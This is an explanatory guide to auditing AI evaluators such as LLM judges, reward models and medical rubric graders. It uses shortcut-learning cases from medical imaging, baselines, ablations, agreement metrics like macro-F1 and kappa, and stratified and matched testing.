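The strength of the effect is uncertain. For the MedGemma model's answers, the paper reports the classifier's accuracy as 88.6% in one analysis and 79.2% in another. HealthBench also applies some criteria to many conversations. If the same wording appears in both the training and test sets, a classifier can memorize the usual verdict, so an auditor who repeats the experiment should keep all copies of a criterion in the same set.

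### A fair judge is predictable too

Some criteria are harder to meet than others, and that alone would let a classifier predict verdicts from the criterion's wording, even if the judge never made a mistake. If 90% of answers meet an easy criterion and 10% meet a hard one, a classifier that sees only the criterion can guess "met" for the easy one and "unmet" for the hard one and be right 90% of the time.

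In real rubrics, some criteria are met far more often than others. In *DistressBench* (2026), a test of how language models support people in crisis, the share of criteria counted as met ranged from 0.05 for those about disclaimers to 0.90 for those about moralising. Borgohain and Mariathas found that differences among 34 HealthBench criteria explained 15.8% of the variation in physicians' verdicts.

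The link with negative words also has an innocent explanation. Some criteria describe faults and carry negative points, so a good answer should not meet them. The judge's instructions in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) give the example of a criterion that the response is overly verbose, which the judge should mark as unmet when the response is concise. A classifier can therefore learn that wording about faults usually goes with "unmet" even when the judge's marks are correct.

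Bagaria and colleagues acknowledge that difficulty could explain their result, so they also ran experiments that reversed the answer or the criterion. Another check is to train the same classifier on physicians' verdicts for the same answers. If it predicts the physicians just as well, the judge doesn't depend on the wording more than they do. If it predicts the physicians less well, the result is harder to interpret, because disagreement among physicians also makes their verdicts less predictable.

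The judge's mistakes are more informative. The auditor can take only the criteria that physicians marked as unmet and test whether their wording predicts which ones the judge wrongly marks as met. How hard a criterion is to meet matters much less in this comparison, because every answer in it failed its criterion.

The formula from imaging should not be used for AI judges, because it can give a low score to a judge that makes no errors. In the example with the easy and the hard criterion, the perfect judge has an AUC of 1.0 and the rubric-only classifier has an AUC of 0.9, so the formula would give 1.0 − 0.9 + 0.5 = 0.6.

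### Stronger judges and baselines that skip the answer

The judge in the rubric experiment was a small model from 2024, so the result is weak evidence about the judges now in use. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) is the closest test of current judges. It compared GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with simple rules that don't use the answer, taking human ratings as the reference. It did not try to predict the judges' verdicts from the rubric.

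One dataset, LFQA, contains long answers to questions from a Reddit forum. A rule based only on whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user wrote the answer matched the human rating 68.1% of the time. The three judges matched the human rating 65.0% to 71.6% of the time, and none of their match rates differed significantly from the rule's. On HelpSteer2, a set of rated chatbot replies, always making the same guess was right 60.0% of the time, while the judges were right 39.2% to 54.6% of the time.

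The 70% agreement on LFQA is not evidence that the judge read the answers carefully, because a rule that doesn't involve reading them does about as well. But these figures do not show that the judges ignored the answers or recognised who wrote them. Counting exact matches favours a constant guess when many ratings fall on the same level, and a judge that is consistently one level too strict can still rank answers well.

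The same problem affects medical grading. *MAM-AI* (2026), which describes a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, compared several judges with physicians who had marked 77% of criteria as met. A judge that always answers "met" would agree with them about 77% of the time, so the study reported agreement separately for met and unmet criteria. The most lenient judges agreed with the physicians almost perfectly on the met criteria but poorly on the unmet ones. GPT-5 was too strict, marking criteria as met nearly 19 percentage points less often than the physicians did.

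An auditor can easily build baselines of this kind from the records made in step one. A useful set would include one that always gives the same verdict, one that uses only the identity of the model that wrote the answer, and one that uses only the answer's length. *What Do Audio-Language Judges of Generated Music Listen For?* (2026) cites a study of written descriptions of emotion in which simple models given only the writer model's identity and the answer's length matched trained judges.

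### Removing or swapping the question

An auditor can also keep the answer and remove the question. Xu, Dong and colleagues did this with reward models for mathematics in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025). A language model wrote several solutions to each problem, the reward model chose the one with the highest score, and the researchers counted how often the chosen solution was correct. They then repeated the selection with the question removed, and again with it replaced by a question from a different problem. The table shows the percentage of chosen solutions that were correct, averaged over four sets of problems.

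| Reward model | No selection | Right question | No question | Wrong question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1.5B, choosing from 16 solutions | 64.4 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 65.4 |
| Llama 8B, choosing from 8 solutions | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 24.0 |

The Skywork model improved the result by 2.1 points with the question and by 1.7 without it. For the Llama model, the gains were 10.4 and 7.4 points. Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models mostly check whether a solution is coherent and make little use of the problem.

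That reading is too strong. A mathematical solution usually repeats the numbers in the problem, and many errors are visible in the working, so a careful human could also grade much of it without the question. Substituting the wrong question also removed the Llama model's entire gain, which could not have happened if the model made no use of the question. Running both versions is therefore more informative than running either alone.

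Questions matter more when the right answer depends on the patient. A dose that is correct for a healthy adult can harm a child or someone with liver disease, and the answer may not mention who it is for. Auditors of medical evaluators should run this test on such cases. If the evaluator picks the same answers with and without the patient's details, it is probably not using those details.

In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) found a case in which the question did matter. They correlated reward models' average score for each question's answers with the average human rating. The correlations ranged from 0.40 to 0.58 with the real questions, but fell to between −0.03 and 0.15 when they replaced every question with the same general instruction. The new instruction may have disrupted the models' scoring as well as removing information, a risk whenever an auditor gives damaged inputs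 to an evaluator that has already been trained.

### Removing the answer

To test the opposite case, the same paper keeps each question and replaces every answer with one polite stock reply. Any differences in score must come from the questions. These differences cannot change the ranking of answers to the same question, so they matter only when scores are compared across questions or against a pass mark. For example, if the topic adds 2 points, an answer that would have scored 3 scores 5 and clears a pass mark of 4.

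A score may vary with the question for a good reason, since some questions attract better answers. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested this by estimating each question's typical score from a separate set of answers, subtracting it, and keeping the 30% of answers with the highest remaining scores across all questions. The subtraction lowered the selected answers' average human rating, on HelpSteer's 0-to-4 scale, by 0.07 to 0.33 for all six main reward models. For two current judges, the rating fell by about 0.1 with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 0.2 with Claude Haiku 5.5. The part of the score that depended on the question had been helping to select better answers. An auditor who finds such a part should compare it with expert ratings before calling it a shortcut.

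### Why shuffled words are not like shuffled pixels

A single word often has meaning by itself, unlike a single pixel. If an auditor shuffles the words of a discharge summary, "sepsis", "dialysis" and "metastatic" are still there, and a model can reasonably use them to predict whether the patient will return to hospital. Shuffling a medical answer also leaves the name of the correct drug intact. A good score on shuffled words may therefore reflect real content, whereas a good score on shuffled pixels more often suggests that the model is using traces of the scanner.

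Shuffling words removes the relations between them. "Give aspirin, not warfarin" and "Give warfarin, not aspirin" give opposite advice but contain the same words, so no model can distinguish them once the order is random. Shuffling also removes information about which dose goes with which drug and the order of steps in an argument. An expert grader needs all of this, including the negation. If an evaluator trained on shuffled answers agrees with experts almost as well as one trained on intact answers, either the test cases rarely depend on these relations or the second evaluator has not learned to use them.

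Ong Ly and colleagues also shuffled the letters within each word of the discharge summaries. This is closer to shuffling pixels, because it destroys the vocabulary and leaves only features such as the mix of letters. The model for this shuffled text still had an AUC of 0.63 within its own hospital, but its AUC fell to 0.51 on shuffled summaries from another hospital network, so what it had learned was specific to its own hospital. Shuffling all the characters in graded answers would preserve length, the number of digits and the formatting symbols, so the score of a model trained on the shuffled answers would show how well those cues alone predict the verdict.

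For a reward model, an auditor with access to the preference data can train a second model on shuffled answers and compare the two on held-out pairs. An AI judge has no such training set, but the auditor can collect its verdicts on intact answers and train a classifier to predict them from the shuffled versions. Giving the judge shuffled text directly is less useful. It may mark every criterion as unmet because the text is unreadable, which would not show how it grades a fluent answer with the wrong content.

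## Step three: testing on new sources and new experts

External validation tests a model on data from a source not used in its training. A model that relies on one hospital's tags should lose accuracy at a hospital that uses different ones. The test leaves the evidence intact, so it avoids the main weakness of step two, where the model had to respond to damaged inputs.

### The pneumonia model at a third hospital

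Zech and colleagues used 158,323 chest radiographs: 112,120 from the NIH, 42,396 from Mount Sinai and 3,807 from Indiana University's patient network. They trained a neural network on pooled NIH and Mount Sinai radiographs and kept all of Indiana's for testing. The AUC was 0.931 on new patients from the NIH and Mount Sinai and 0.815 on Indiana's patients (95% confidence interval 0.745 to 0.885).

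Much of the higher score came from recognising the hospital, since ranking patients by hospital alone already gave an AUC of 0.861. The network that identified the hospital used cues beyond the metal tokens. In a sample of 100 NIH radiographs, each divided into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions per image were each enough to identify the NIH with at least 95% certainty, so cropping out the corners would probably not have removed the cue.

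The pooled model read lungs at least as well at Indiana as at the hospitals it was trained on. Its AUC was 0.815 at Indiana, 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within the NIH, and knowing the hospital could not help it in any of these tests. Its AUC of 0.931 was misleading because knowing the hospital could raise that score. Networks trained on a single hospital scored lower at Indiana, with AUCs of 0.725 and 0.756.

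Besides its tags, Indiana differed from the other two in its patients, who were all outpatients, and its labels, which came from people instead of software. The drop alone therefore could not show that the hospital cue was responsible. Better evidence comes from the five cohorts that differed only in how pneumonia cases were split between Mount Sinai and the NIH. The table gives their results.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUC on new patients from both | AUC at Indiana |
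|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

A roughly tenfold difference in either direction (9% against 1%) raised the internal AUC from 0.739 to 0.860 or 0.807, but did not raise the AUC at Indiana. All five networks were tested on the same Indiana radiographs, so Indiana's patients and labels cannot explain why the gap between internal and Indiana AUC widened with the imbalance. The AUC at Indiana fell, as it would if the networks had learned to rely more on recognizing the hospital and less on signs of disease. The fall is uncertain, because Indiana had only 39 radiographs with pneumonia and the confidence intervals there are nearly 0.2 wide and overlap.

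An auditor who has a reward model's preference data could run a similar experiment. The auditor would train one reward model on pairs in which one language model's answer nearly always wins, and another on pairs in which that answer wins half the time. If the first reward model does better on new pairs from the same collection but no better on answers from unseen language models, it has probably learned that one language model's style.

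### An embolism model that scored higher elsewhere

Scores can also rise on external data. In *External validation of a top-ranked model from the RSNA pulmonary embolism detection*, Hahlbohm, Starke and colleagues (2026) tested a model that detects pulmonary embolism, a clot in the arteries of the lung, on CT scans. The model had come second in a 2020 competition of the Radiological Society of North America. Its developer had reported an AUC of 0.89, and the model reached 0.94 on 1,038 patients at a hospital in Dresden. Such a rise is unusual. In a review the team cites, 81% of algorithms did worse on external data, and nearly a quarter lost at least 0.10.

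The higher score does not prove that the model generalises perfectly. The team excluded scans with ambiguous radiology reports, which probably made the test easier, and used thinner CT slices than the competition had. About half of the patients had an embolism, far more than in ordinary practice, but the AUC barely changed when the team resampled the data to embolism rates between 5% and 25%, so the high rate does not explain the higher score.

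The overall score also hid the model's poor detection of small clots. At a threshold of 0.50, the model missed none of the 136 central clots, 55 of the 303 in medium-sized branches and 45 of the 72 confined to small branches. The competition did not require entrants to detect clots confined to small branches, so the developer had not trained the model to find them. In one patient without an embolism, the model misidentified a chest drain as a clot. The team discovered this by covering parts of the scan in turn and recording how the output changed. A drain may look like a clot on CT, so this one case does not show that the model had learned to associate drains with embolism.

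Some of the model's apparent errors were errors in the reference standard. The team rechecked the scans behind its 17 apparent false alarms and found that five contained an embolism the first labelling had missed. Two others remained unclear.

A drop on external data shows that the score depended on something that differs between the two sources. That may be a cue, but harder cases, a different scanner or a stricter labelling rule can also lower the score. A steady score is ambiguous too, because easier cases can make up for a lost cue. It helps to have human experts judge the same new cases. If they also do worse, or agree less with one another, the cases are probably harder.

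### Cues found at every source

External validation will not reveal a model's reliance on a cue that is present at both the old and the new source. Zech and colleagues give the example of chest drains. Doctors everywhere insert them to treat a collapsed lung, so a model that detects drains instead of collapsed lungs could do well at many new hospitals. It would fail in an emergency department, where patients arrive without a drain. Portable scanners could mislead a pneumonia model in the same way, and models for detecting COVID-19 have also relied on cues that hospitals share.

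Many of the cues that could mislead an AI evaluator also appear in new sources. Strong language models generally tend to write long, polished and confident answers, so an evaluator that rewards polish could agree with experts just as well on answers from a model it has never graded. Testing on a new model is more likely to expose an evaluator that rewards the habits of one model family. The auditor should therefore check the list from step one and choose a new source in which the suspected cue is absent or no longer correlated with quality.

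### How closely a grader can agree with physicians

External tests usually score an imaging model by AUC and a rubric grader by its agreement with experts. What counts as good agreement depends on how well the experts agree with one another. OpenAI checked HealthBench's original grader, GPT-4.1, against physicians. According to Borgohain and Mariathas, it reached a macro-F1 of 0.709 and agreed with the physicians about as well as they agreed with each other. The data contain 60,896 verdicts from 186 physicians, and usually two physicians judged whether an answer met a given criterion.

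Macro-F1 gives equal weight to the two possible verdicts, "met" and "not met". For each verdict,

F1 = 2 × TP / (2 × TP + FP + FN)

Here TP is the number of cases where the grader and the reference both gave that verdict, FP the number where only the grader did, and FN the number where only the reference did. Macro-F1 is the average of the two F1 values. The table below shows invented verdicts from two physicians on 1,000 cases, with about the same share of "met" verdicts (77%) and of split decisions (22.5%) as in HealthBench.

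| | Second physician: met | Second physician: not met |
|---|---|---|
| First physician: met | 658 | 112 |
| First physician: not met | 113 | 117 |

F1 is 1,316 / (1,316 + 225) = 0.85 for "met" and 234 / (234 + 225) = 0.51 for "not met", so the macro-F1 is 0.68. The two physicians agree on 77.5% of cases. A grader that always answers "met" would match the first physician almost as often, on 77% of cases, but its macro-F1 would be 0.44 because its F1 for "not met" would be zero.

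The same table shows how disagreement between physicians limits any grader's score. When two physicians split, no verdict can match both. A grader that matched both physicians on all 775 cases where they agree would have a macro-F1 of 0.80 against each physician's verdicts if it marked every split case as met, and 0.86 if it marked every one as not met. GPT-4.1's 0.709 is close to the score of one physician measured against another, but well below the best possible score. These limits are approximate because some cases had more than two physicians.

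A grader may rely on a shortcut even if it agrees with physicians as well as another physician would. Two graders could make the same number of mistakes and both have a macro-F1 of 0.709, while one's mistakes are scattered and the other's all favour long answers. The second grader would distort a comparison between a terse model and a wordy one.

Later graders have scored about the same on this data. *MeditronFO* (Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.698 for Gemma-4-31B, an open-weight Google model, and 0.672 for a physician compared with the other physicians. *Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026) compared the majority vote of five AI judges, including Claude Opus 5.5, with the physicians' majority verdict on a sample of cases without ties, and found a macro-F1 of 0.681. The same five judges scored 0.619 with HealthBench's official grading prompt. The studies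 used different references, so small differences between their scores mean little.

Graders with similar agreement with physicians can give very different scores. OpenAI reported a HealthBench score of 53.0% for its model gpt-oss-120b, with GPT-4.1 as the grader. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues generated new answers with the same model at the same reasoning setting, and Gemma-4-31B gave them 59.9%. On the benchmark's hard subset, the score was 22.8% with GPT-4.1 and 34.4% with Gemma-4-31B. Scores from two graders should therefore not appear in one ranking, even if both graders have passed a check against physicians.

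### The German benchmark and a fair comparison with physicians

Philipp and colleagues had ten physicians mark the same 200 German questions, with five models' short answers to each. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two raters would agree if each gave verdicts at random in their usual proportions. In the HealthBench example above, it is 0.77 × 0.77 + 0.23 × 0.23 = 0.65, so the observed agreement of 0.775 gives a kappa of only 0.36.

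The best AI judge, Gemini 3 Flash, had a kappa of 0.694 with the consensus of the ten physicians, while pairs of physicians averaged 0.612. These figures aren't directly comparable, because physicians' individual errors partly cancel out in a consensus, which makes it easier to agree with than a single physician. Philipp and colleagues made the comparison fair by holding out each physician in turn and comparing that physician with the consensus of the other nine. The average kappa was then 0.709, slightly above the judge's.

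The study also allowed raters to abstain when they lacked the expertise to judge an answer. The typical physician abstained on 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest. Seven of the nine AI judges abstained on at most about 0.5% of answers, and Gemini 3 Flash never did. The kappas exclude abstentions, so each physician's kappa omits the answers they felt unable to judge, while Gemini 3 Flash's omits none for this reason. An auditor should report how often the physicians and the AI judges abstained, alongside their agreement.

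### New answers, new countries and new panels

An auditor can test an evaluator on answers from models it has not graded before, on another specialty, language or institution, or against a new panel of experts. The spine and obesity cases in *CLR-voyance* showed that the specialty can matter a great deal. A drop in performance is easier to interpret if the auditor changes only one of these at a time.

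*ClinConsensus* trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, as a judge on physicians' verdicts about answers from 12 language models, then tested it on answers from 11 others. Two separate groups of physicians had marked the test answers. The first had 90 members, mostly residents still in training, and the second had 45, mostly fully qualified attending physicians. Training raised the judge's macro-F1 from 0.782 to 0.844 with the first group and from 0.771 to 0.808 with the second, so the improvement carried over to unseen models. However, the data were split by model and not by case, so the judge may have seen the same questions and criteria in training.

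The two groups of physicians agreed with each other more when marking DeepSeek V3.2's answers (macro-F1 of 0.837) than when marking Kimi K2.5's (0.706). A judge's score could therefore fall by about 0.13 from the first model to the second even if the judge took no shortcut. Different numbers of physicians marked each model's answers, so some of the variation may come from the raters.

Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues provide the human comparison needed to interpret such a drop. Their judge, Gemma-4-31B, chooses the better of two medical answers, and they compared it with clinicians on 1,325 pairs that at least two clinicians had reviewed. The table shows agreement (kappa) with the other clinicians' most common verdict, for all pairs and for pairs that include an answer from a particular model.

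| Pairs that include | Number of pairs | A clinician | The AI judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any model | 1,325 | 0.309 | 0.361 |
| Meditron-DPO | 442 | 0.338 | 0.449 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 144 | 0.350 | 0.309 |
| Claude-3.7-Sonnet | 133 | 0.319 | 0.270 |

Clinicians agreed about as well on the Claude pairs as on the rest, so harder cases are unlikely to explain the judge's low figure there, but with only 133 pairs, chance still could. The researchers used the judge to rank their own new models, whose answers appeared in just 3 of the 1,325 pairs, so the judge had almost no direct validation on those models.

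Their data also show that measured agreement depends on which cases are included. The judge's kappa was 0.595 on the 576 pairs where all the clinicians agreed, compared with 0.361 on all pairs. Removing disputed cases is reasonable when the goal is a clean reference, but it produces a higher figure than the judge would achieve on ordinary work. Greater capability does not guarantee closer agreement either, since the frontier model GPT-5.6 Sol matched the clinicians on 65.5% of the unanimous pairs, less often than any of the open-weight judges in the study.

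A rubric written for one country can be wrong in another. *JHealthBench-L* adapted 79 HealthBench consultations to Japan with physicians' help and compared the results with those from a plain machine translation. The machine-translated rubrics still referred to foreign emergency numbers, drugs and blood-pressure guidelines. The two versions led to different verdicts 17.7% of the time on criteria changed in the adaptation, compared with 7.3% when the same thing was graded twice.

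The ranking of 18 language models hardly showed this. Its Kendall correlation between the two versions was 0.817, which means that about 14 of the 153 pairs of models swapped places. An auditor who looked only at the ranking would miss most of the wrong verdicts, which matter more when the evaluator has to approve or reject individual answers.

### Fresh experts with the same tastes

HealthBench's check used physicians from the same group of 262 that wrote its criteria. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) used a more independent panel of three senior physicians who had not helped write the rubrics. They marked 159 answers without seeing each other's verdicts or the AI grader's, and their majority vote was the reference. However, all the answers came from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so the check covered only one model's style.

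The same study's rule was to accept the grader if its macro-F1 was at least the lower quartile of the reviewers' own values, or if the 95% confidence interval for its macro-F1 included the reviewers' average. The first condition ties the standard to what experts achieve. The second is easier to meet with a small sample, because the interval is wider. A stricter rule would require the lower end of the interval to be above a limit chosen in advance.

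Even an independent panel may share the preferences of the raters who produced the training data, such as a preference for bullet points. An evaluator that rewards bullet points will then agree with both groups, so the agreement score cannot reveal the shared preference. In *ClinConsensus*, the two groups differed in seniority but worked in the same health system, so a preference common to Chinese physicians would have raised the judge's agreement with both.

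The auditor needs a panel that is unlikely to share the suspected taste, or a reference that does not depend on taste, because adding more raters of the same kind will not solve the problem. For example, specialists could replace the online workers who labelled a preference dataset, or experts could grade plain-text versions of the answers while the evaluator grades the originals. For some criteria, the auditor can check the facts directly, such as whether a dose matches the prescribing guideline.

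### When AI judges agree with one another

Expert time is expensive, so developers often check one AI judge against another. Gumus found that two judges from different model families agreed on 94% of criterion decisions in *EvidenceAgentBench*, before physicians had graded any answers. Agreement can be this high partly because most criteria are usually met. Even so, the judges' disagreement over a single penalty, for citing an irrelevant source, was enough to change the ranking of the systems.

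Agreement can be much lower when judges compare whole answers. In an experiment in *When Rubrics Fail* (2026), three strong graders from different model families applied HealthBench's procedure to pairs of answers after another model had inserted errors. Each grader's scores determined whether a pair was a win, a tie or a loss, and all three graders agreed on only 37.7% of the pairs.

Disagreement of this kind suggests that the rubric is unclear and that clarifying it would help. In October 2026, Han and Kim tested whether clarifying a rubric also brings AI judges' ratings closer to people's. Five AI judges from three companies first marked a set of examples, which revealed the parts of the rubric they disagreed on most. An AI editor then rewrote those parts without access to any human ratings. As a control, the editor rewrote an equal number of other parts in the same way.

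On SummEval, a set of news summaries rated by experts, the clearer rubric raised the judges' agreement with one another from 0.577 to 0.646 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Rewriting the control parts had almost no effect. The clearer rubric did not make the judges more accurate, as their rank correlation with the experts went from 0.501 to 0.494, a change well within chance.

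A vague criterion can have several reasonable readings, and an editor without human ratings cannot know which one the experts intended. It may choose a different one, and all the judges will then consistently apply the wrong reading. In a preliminary check by Han and Kim, two judges also made the same mistake on a criterion that fails any response that asks the user follow-up questions. Both marked the criterion as met for a response consisting only of such questions, although one had correctly explained that the response should fail.

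On HealthBench, the rewriting improved neither kind of agreement. The macro-F1 with physicians fell from 0.681 to 0.659, but not significantly after correction for the number of tests. This was a weak test of the method because the editor had changed only 5 of the 34 criteria, and those 5 covered 15% of the test decisions. Han and Kim recommend using disagreement among judges to find unclear criteria, and a small set of human ratings or the original instructions to decide what those criteria should mean.

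## Step four: splitting and matching the test cases

External validation will not expose a model that relies on a cue found at every hospital, such as a chest drain. An auditor can still detect this reliance by sorting the test cases. In stratified testing, the auditor reports performance separately for subgroups, such as cases with and without the cue. In matched testing, the auditor selects cases so that the suspected cues no longer predict the label. For both tests, someone has to identify which cases contain the cue.

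### Collapsed lungs with and without a chest drain

In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019), Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues examined a network that detects collapsed lungs and 13 other conditions in the NIH chest radiographs. A radiologist reviewed the network's mistakes and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed had no chest drain. The radiologist then labelled the test images for drains, and the team calculated an AUC of 0.94 for collapsed lungs with a drain and 0.77 for those without, compared with 0.87 overall. The overall figure hid the weakness because 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set already had a drain.

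The patients without a drain matter most, because an untreated collapsed lung is life-threatening and the network was worst at detecting these cases. A drain means that a doctor has already found and treated the collapsed lung, so an alarm from the network adds little. In an emergency department, where few patients have a drain yet, the network's AUC would probably be closer to 0.77 than to 0.87.

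Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, repeated the test with new networks trained on CheXpert, a Stanford collection of radiographs. Two data science students with no experience in medical imaging labelled the drains, so this kind of check does not always need a specialist. Every test set had 300 images of collapsed lungs and 300 other images, so group size cannot explain the results. The table gives the AUCs from both studies.

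| Training images | Test images | Mixed | With drains | Without drains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | NIH | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| CheXpert | CheXpert | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| CheXpert | NIH | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.66 |

The last row combines this test with external validation. All the scores fell at the new source, but the network still did much better on patients with drains. Someone who saw only the fall from 0.81 to 0.74 would not have learned about the drains. More training data also did little to close the gap, which narrowed on CheXpert only from 10 points to 8 as the training set grew from 4,000 to 24,000 images.

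If an auditor compares every subgroup with the same healthy patients, the overall AUC is a weighted average:

overall AUC = share of sick patients with the cue × their AUC + share without the cue × their AUC

Half of the collapsed lungs in the mixed CheXpert test had a drain, so the formula gives 0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.77 = 0.81, which matches the observed value. For the NIH network, the formula gives 0.91 but the observed value was 0.87, so Oakden-Rayner and colleagues probably did not use the same healthy images for both groups.

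A gap between subgroups does not prove that the network uses the drain, because collapsed lungs with drains might be larger or more accurately labelled. Images that show a drain but no collapsed lung would help settle the question, since a network that relies on drains should give them high scores. The test sets of Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues contained no such images.

### Three ways to find a subgroup

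Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compared three methods. In the first, an expert chooses the subgroups in advance and labels the test cases. The team did this for a hip-fracture network from Adelaide with an AUC of 0.994. At its chosen threshold, the network detected 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of the subtle ones. This method can produce a common standard for reporting, but it misses any subgroup the expert did not think of, and a new treatment can make the list of subgroups out of date.

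In the second method, an expert reviews the model's errors, which is how the radiologist discovered the drains. This takes less labelling because the expert labels only the groups that look suspicious. However, the expert has to notice the pattern, and a rare but dangerous subgroup may produce too few errors to stand out.

The third method is clustering, in which software groups similar cases and the auditor compares the groups' error rates. The team clustered the positive cases by the network's internal features. This worked well for collapsed lungs, where 17% of the cases in the high-error group had a drain, compared with 84% in the low-error group.

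Clustering failed on MURA, a collection of bone and joint X-rays labelled normal or abnormal. The network's AUC was 0.98 for cases with metal hardware and 0.76 for cases with degenerative joint disease, but the clusters barely separated either subgroup from the other cases. Hardware appeared in 29% of the high-error cluster and 26% of the low-error cluster, and degenerative disease in 12% and 8%. Clustering can find a subgroup only if the features distinguish it from the other cases. The low AUC for degenerative disease may partly reflect bad labels, since only 60% of those cases were labelled abnormal.

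For an AI evaluator, the subgroups fixed in advance come from the list made in step one. To review errors, the auditor reads the answers on which the evaluator and the experts disagree. The auditor should also read a sample of answers on which they agree, because a feature that is common among the errors may be just as common among the other answers.

### Finding subgroups without metadata

Hospitals often lack the records needed to split the cases, so recent methods try to infer subgroups from the images. *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) clustered images using the classifier's predictions and features from a general-purpose image model. The method was first tested by adding artificial hospital tags more often to images of sick patients. Without labels for the tags, it found groups whose accuracy reflected the gap the tags had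 caused.

On real chest radiographs, the method found groups where the classifier's accuracy was below 60%, compared with around 90% for most groups. Splitting by recorded variables such as age and sex produced no group that weak. In a set of skin images, accuracy was only 5% in one group of 721 benign and 17 malignant lesions, so the classifier must have called nearly all the benign lesions malignant. The software groups images partly by the classifier's predictions, which tends to put false alarms together, so a very low accuracy in one group is less surprising than it looks. The skin groups tended to share a colour or size, which gives a clinician something to investigate, but the chest groups didn't match any recorded patient trait well.

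Clustering by a network's own features has another weakness, according to *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (Halimi, Themyr and Abreu, 2026). Training tends to remove differences in noise and sharpness from these features, so they may not reveal that such differences cause errors. The researchers instead grouped radiographs by the proportions of fine detail and broad, smooth variation in each image. The AUC varied more between these groups than between random groups of the same size with the same mix of sick and healthy patients, in some cases nearly twice as much. Auditors should also compare their groups with matched random ones, since any way of dividing a small test set will produce some differences by chance.

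A third approach sorts cases into named groups. In *Beyond Metadata*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models to infer attributes such as age band and image quality from the image, then corrected these guesses using a small set with real records. On retinal photographs, the resulting groups agreed with the records on the most important attribute for 83% of images, compared with 38% for ordinary clustering. On chest radiographs, a method that clusters heatmaps had higher agreement, at 84% compared with 71% for the inferred attributes. Named groups are easier to act on, but the auditor has to choose the attributes in advance, which is also the main weakness of an expert's list.

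Subgroups also overlap, so an auditor who splits on one variable at a time could attribute an effect to the wrong variable. This is a reason to match on several variables at once. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* accounted for overlap when it examined the causes of missed abnormalities in breast imaging. Architectural distortion, a disturbance in the normal pattern of breast tissue, raised the risk of a miss even after the analysis adjusted for breast density, race and age. Density and race had no significant association with misses.

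### A hip-fracture model that fell to chance

Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, collected 23,602 hip radiographs from the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York. They tried to predict 20 variables from the image alone, and did better than chance on all of them: whether there was a fracture, five facts about the patient and 14 about the hospital's procedures, such as the scanner and the urgency of the order. The AUC was 1.00 for the model of scanner, 0.79 for whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority, and 0.78 for the fracture itself. The hospital variables predicted fractures with an AUC of 0.89 without any image, so a network that recognised those variables from the image could score well without detecting the fracture itself.

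To test whether the fracture model depended on these variables, the team changed which radiographs without a fracture were in the test set. For each of the 207 test radiographs with a fracture, software selected the most similar radiograph without one, using Gower's measure of dissimilarity. This measure averages the differences across variables, dividing each numerical difference by the variable's range and counting a category as 0 if it matches and 1 if it does not.

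Suppose two patients of the same sex are five years apart in age, only one has recently fallen, and the dataset's age range is 100 years. Their dissimilarity is (0.05 + 0 + 1) / 3 = 0.35. Once each fracture patient has a close match, the matched variables no longer separate the two groups well. The table shows the fracture model's AUC as the team matched on more variables.

| How the team chose patients without a fracture | AUC |
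|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 |
| Matched on age and sex | 0.76 |
| Matched on all five patient variables | 0.67 |
| Matched on patient and hospital variables | 0.52 |

The last result is indistinguishable from chance (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 0.58). Matching on age and sex alone would have made the model look sound, so an audit that matches on only a few convenient variables can give false reassurance.

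Badgeley and colleagues then applied the test to the Adelaide network, which missed a tenth of subtle fractures. Its AUC was 0.99 on both a random sample and a fully matched one. Adelaide had recorded fewer variables, so the network could still have used a cue that nobody matched on. The result still shows that matching can rule out reliance on particular cues as well as reveal it. An auditor needs both the matched test and a subgroup test, because a model can pass the matched test and still have a weak subgroup.

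The two networks differed in ways that may explain the results. The Adelaide network first located the hip joint and then analyzed it at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. The Mount Sinai model used the whole radiograph shrunk to 299 by 299 pixels, and its training set contained only 572 images with fractures. It may have relied on cues because it could barely detect the fractures.

### Is a matched test too hard?

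Matching may make the cases harder. A patient without a fracture who resembles a fracture patient is likely to be old, to have fallen and to have worried a doctor. Other damage or thin bones could make that patient's radiograph difficult for anyone to read. At Mount Sinai, a random sample of about the same size left the AUC almost unchanged, so the drop after matching did not come from using a smaller, balanced test set. The Adelaide result shows that matching does not always lower the score, but those patients came from a different hospital. As with external validation, the direct way to check whether the cases are harder is to have radiologists read both sets.

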